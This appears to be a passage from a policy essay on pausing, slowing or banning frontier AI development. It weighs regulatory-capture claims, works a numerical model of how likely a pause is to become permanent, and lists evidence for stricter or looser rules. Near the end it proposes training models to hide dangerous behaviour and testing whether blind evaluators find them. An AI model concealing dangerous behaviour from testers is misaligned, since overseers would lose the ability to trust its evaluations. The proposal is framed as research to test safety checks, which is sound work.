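### Whether slowing down is enough

Sanders responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that someone racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", not just ease off the gas. Miotti also says that a slower race still ends in superintelligence. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate* that regulation could not make the work safe and that the world needed an immediate, indefinite moratorium.

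Amodei thinks the size of the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build the systems. If he is right, slowing development could be enough without a ban. But a company also has to know when it has become safe to go on, and his plan is weakest on this point. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't explain what would convince it.

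The UK's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulators who can't judge a model's future dangers would end up giving companies a stamp of approval to continue.

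That is a strong objection to relying on tests, but it also applies to a temporary pause. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, nobody can tell when to end the pause. Sanders and Casar would let the pause end once the new department had its rules in place, a condition that measures the government's readiness rather than the models' safety.

Governments could also choose a measure between slowing AI development and stopping it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule that would make companies use fixed shares of their compute for serving customers and for safety research. If those shares were 60% and 30%, 10% would remain for making models more capable. If companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, the rule would amount to a pause. A regulator could tighten or loosen the rule without shutting down existing services, though companies might pass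 off some work on new abilities as safety research.

### Whom a slowdown would suit

Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to hold back newer ones. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the investor Michael Burry made a similar charge, saying that competition was coming up fast and that talk of danger is useful hype before a company goes public.

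Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some reason for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is much weaker than Amodei's five principles. Bullock suggests writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

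The charge is most convincing when companies ask to make the rules among themselves. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit their output, and Holland & Knight warn that a good safety reason might not protect such an agreement in court. AI companies have therefore asked Congress and regulators for an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. If Congress set a limit on the pace of AI development, companies would need no exemption, because they would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with their rivals.

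Trump has made almost the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. A strict limit would indeed hurt the leading companies most, since smaller ones could catch up while the leaders waited. Even if Amodei's motives are entirely selfish, his evaluators might catch a dangerous model.

### Whether a ban could be undone

Supporters of a ban can also argue that an unnecessary ban would be a safer mistake than measures that proved too weak, because legislators can repeal a ban but nobody can undo an extinction. By this reasoning, a government that isn't sure which policy is right should choose the one it can reverse.

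But the power to repeal a ban matters little if nobody uses it. After some years the companies might have closed, their researchers might have found other work, and few politicians would want the blame if lifting the ban ended badly. The argument therefore depends on how likely a pause is to become permanent.

Bostrom's basic model, with its 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch, can test this. Suppose a launch today carries a 30% risk of killing everyone, and a three-year pause would halve that to 15%. The average person can then expect the following:

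- Launching now gives 0.70 × 1,400 = 980 years.
- A pause that ends on time gives 2.9 + 0.928 × 0.85 × 1,400, or about 1,107 years. The 2.9 is the average time people live during the pause, and 0.928 is the share of them still alive at the end.
- A pause that never ends gives 40 years.

If *q* is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, pausing is better when

(1 − *q*) × 1,107 + *q* × 40 > 980, which means *q* < 127/1,067, or about 12%.

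If success would give people only 60 years, launching now is worth 42 years and a pause that ends is worth 50.2. Pausing is then better if *q* is below 8.2/10.2, or about 80%. The limit is much higher because people would lose only two years from a permanent pause compared with launching now, instead of 940. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing should therefore worry far more about a pause that never ends than someone who expects ordinary medical progress.

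Using today's death rate for the pause, instead of the model's higher one, raises the limits from 12% to 17% and from 80% to 84%. The assumption that three years of pause would halve the risk matters more. If the pause cut the risk only from 30% to 25%, it would be slightly worse than launching now in the 1,400-year case, even if it were certain to end on time.

So far the only alternative to the three-year pause has been an immediate launch. Suppose the alternative were a slowdown like Amodei's that delayed the launch by two years, lowered the risk to 25% or 20%, and had no chance of becoming permanent. The table gives the highest chance of becoming permanent that the three-year pause could have and still be the better choice.

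| Alternative to the pause | Success gives 1,400 years | Success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now at 30% risk | 12% | 80% |
| Two-year slowdown, risk falls to 25% | 10% | 53% |
| Two-year slowdown, risk falls to 20% | 4% | 25% |

A pause can therefore look better than doing nothing but worse than a slowdown that works. The figures for the slowdown are invented, and a supporter of a ban could reply that companies racing one another would never achieve them.

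Counting future people changes the calculation again. If their interests far outweigh those of everyone alive today, a three-year delay makes almost no difference, and the choice depends on humanity's chance of a long future. That chance is 70% after an immediate launch and 85% after a pause that ends. If a permanent ban would lose nearly all of that future, because people could never settle other stars without superintelligence, the limit on *q* is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. If humanity could expect half of that future without superintelligence, the limit rises to 43%. If it could expect 70% or more, the pause would be worthwhile even if it were certain to be permanent.

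Legislators can lower *q* by how they write the law. A pause that lapsed after three years unless Congress voted to renew it would be less likely to become permanent than one that lasted until Congress voted to end it. But the three-year pause might also lapse before anyone had made AI safer.

### Evidence for a stricter or looser measure

Anyone choosing between requiring approval before release and pausing development should first ask whether safety tests work. Researchers could train some models to hide dangerous behaviour, then ask testers who don't know which models these are to find them. If the testers caught nearly all of them, including models more capable than the testers' monitoring tools, requiring approval would be a reasonable substitute for a pause. If they missed many, an approved model might be no safer than a rejected one, and the case for a pause would be stronger.

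The White House accord will provide some evidence soon. If companies miss their deadlines or keep auditors away from important records, that will show that voluntary promises need a law behind them. According to thezvi, companies that promised evaluators the same access as employees are already giving them less. Another serious break-in at a company with evaluators and working controls would be worse news, because it would suggest that Amodei's plan was not enough even when a company followed it.

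The speed of progress also matters. If AI begins producing better successors within weeks, a regulator that takes months to examine each one will fall behind, and only a limit on training could allow it to keep up. If progress slows by itself, regulators will have more time to test each model and less need for a pause.

Some evidence would favour looser rules. If developers found that they could correct each new model's faults only by building and studying it, a long pause would do little to reduce the risk. Proof that China was training stronger models in secret would weaken the case for an American pause in particular. But if American and Chinese inspectors verified even a one-year suspension of the largest training runs, a longer one would look much more practical. The case for stricter rules would also be stronger if researchers developed a treatment that slowed ageing without help from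 superintelligence.
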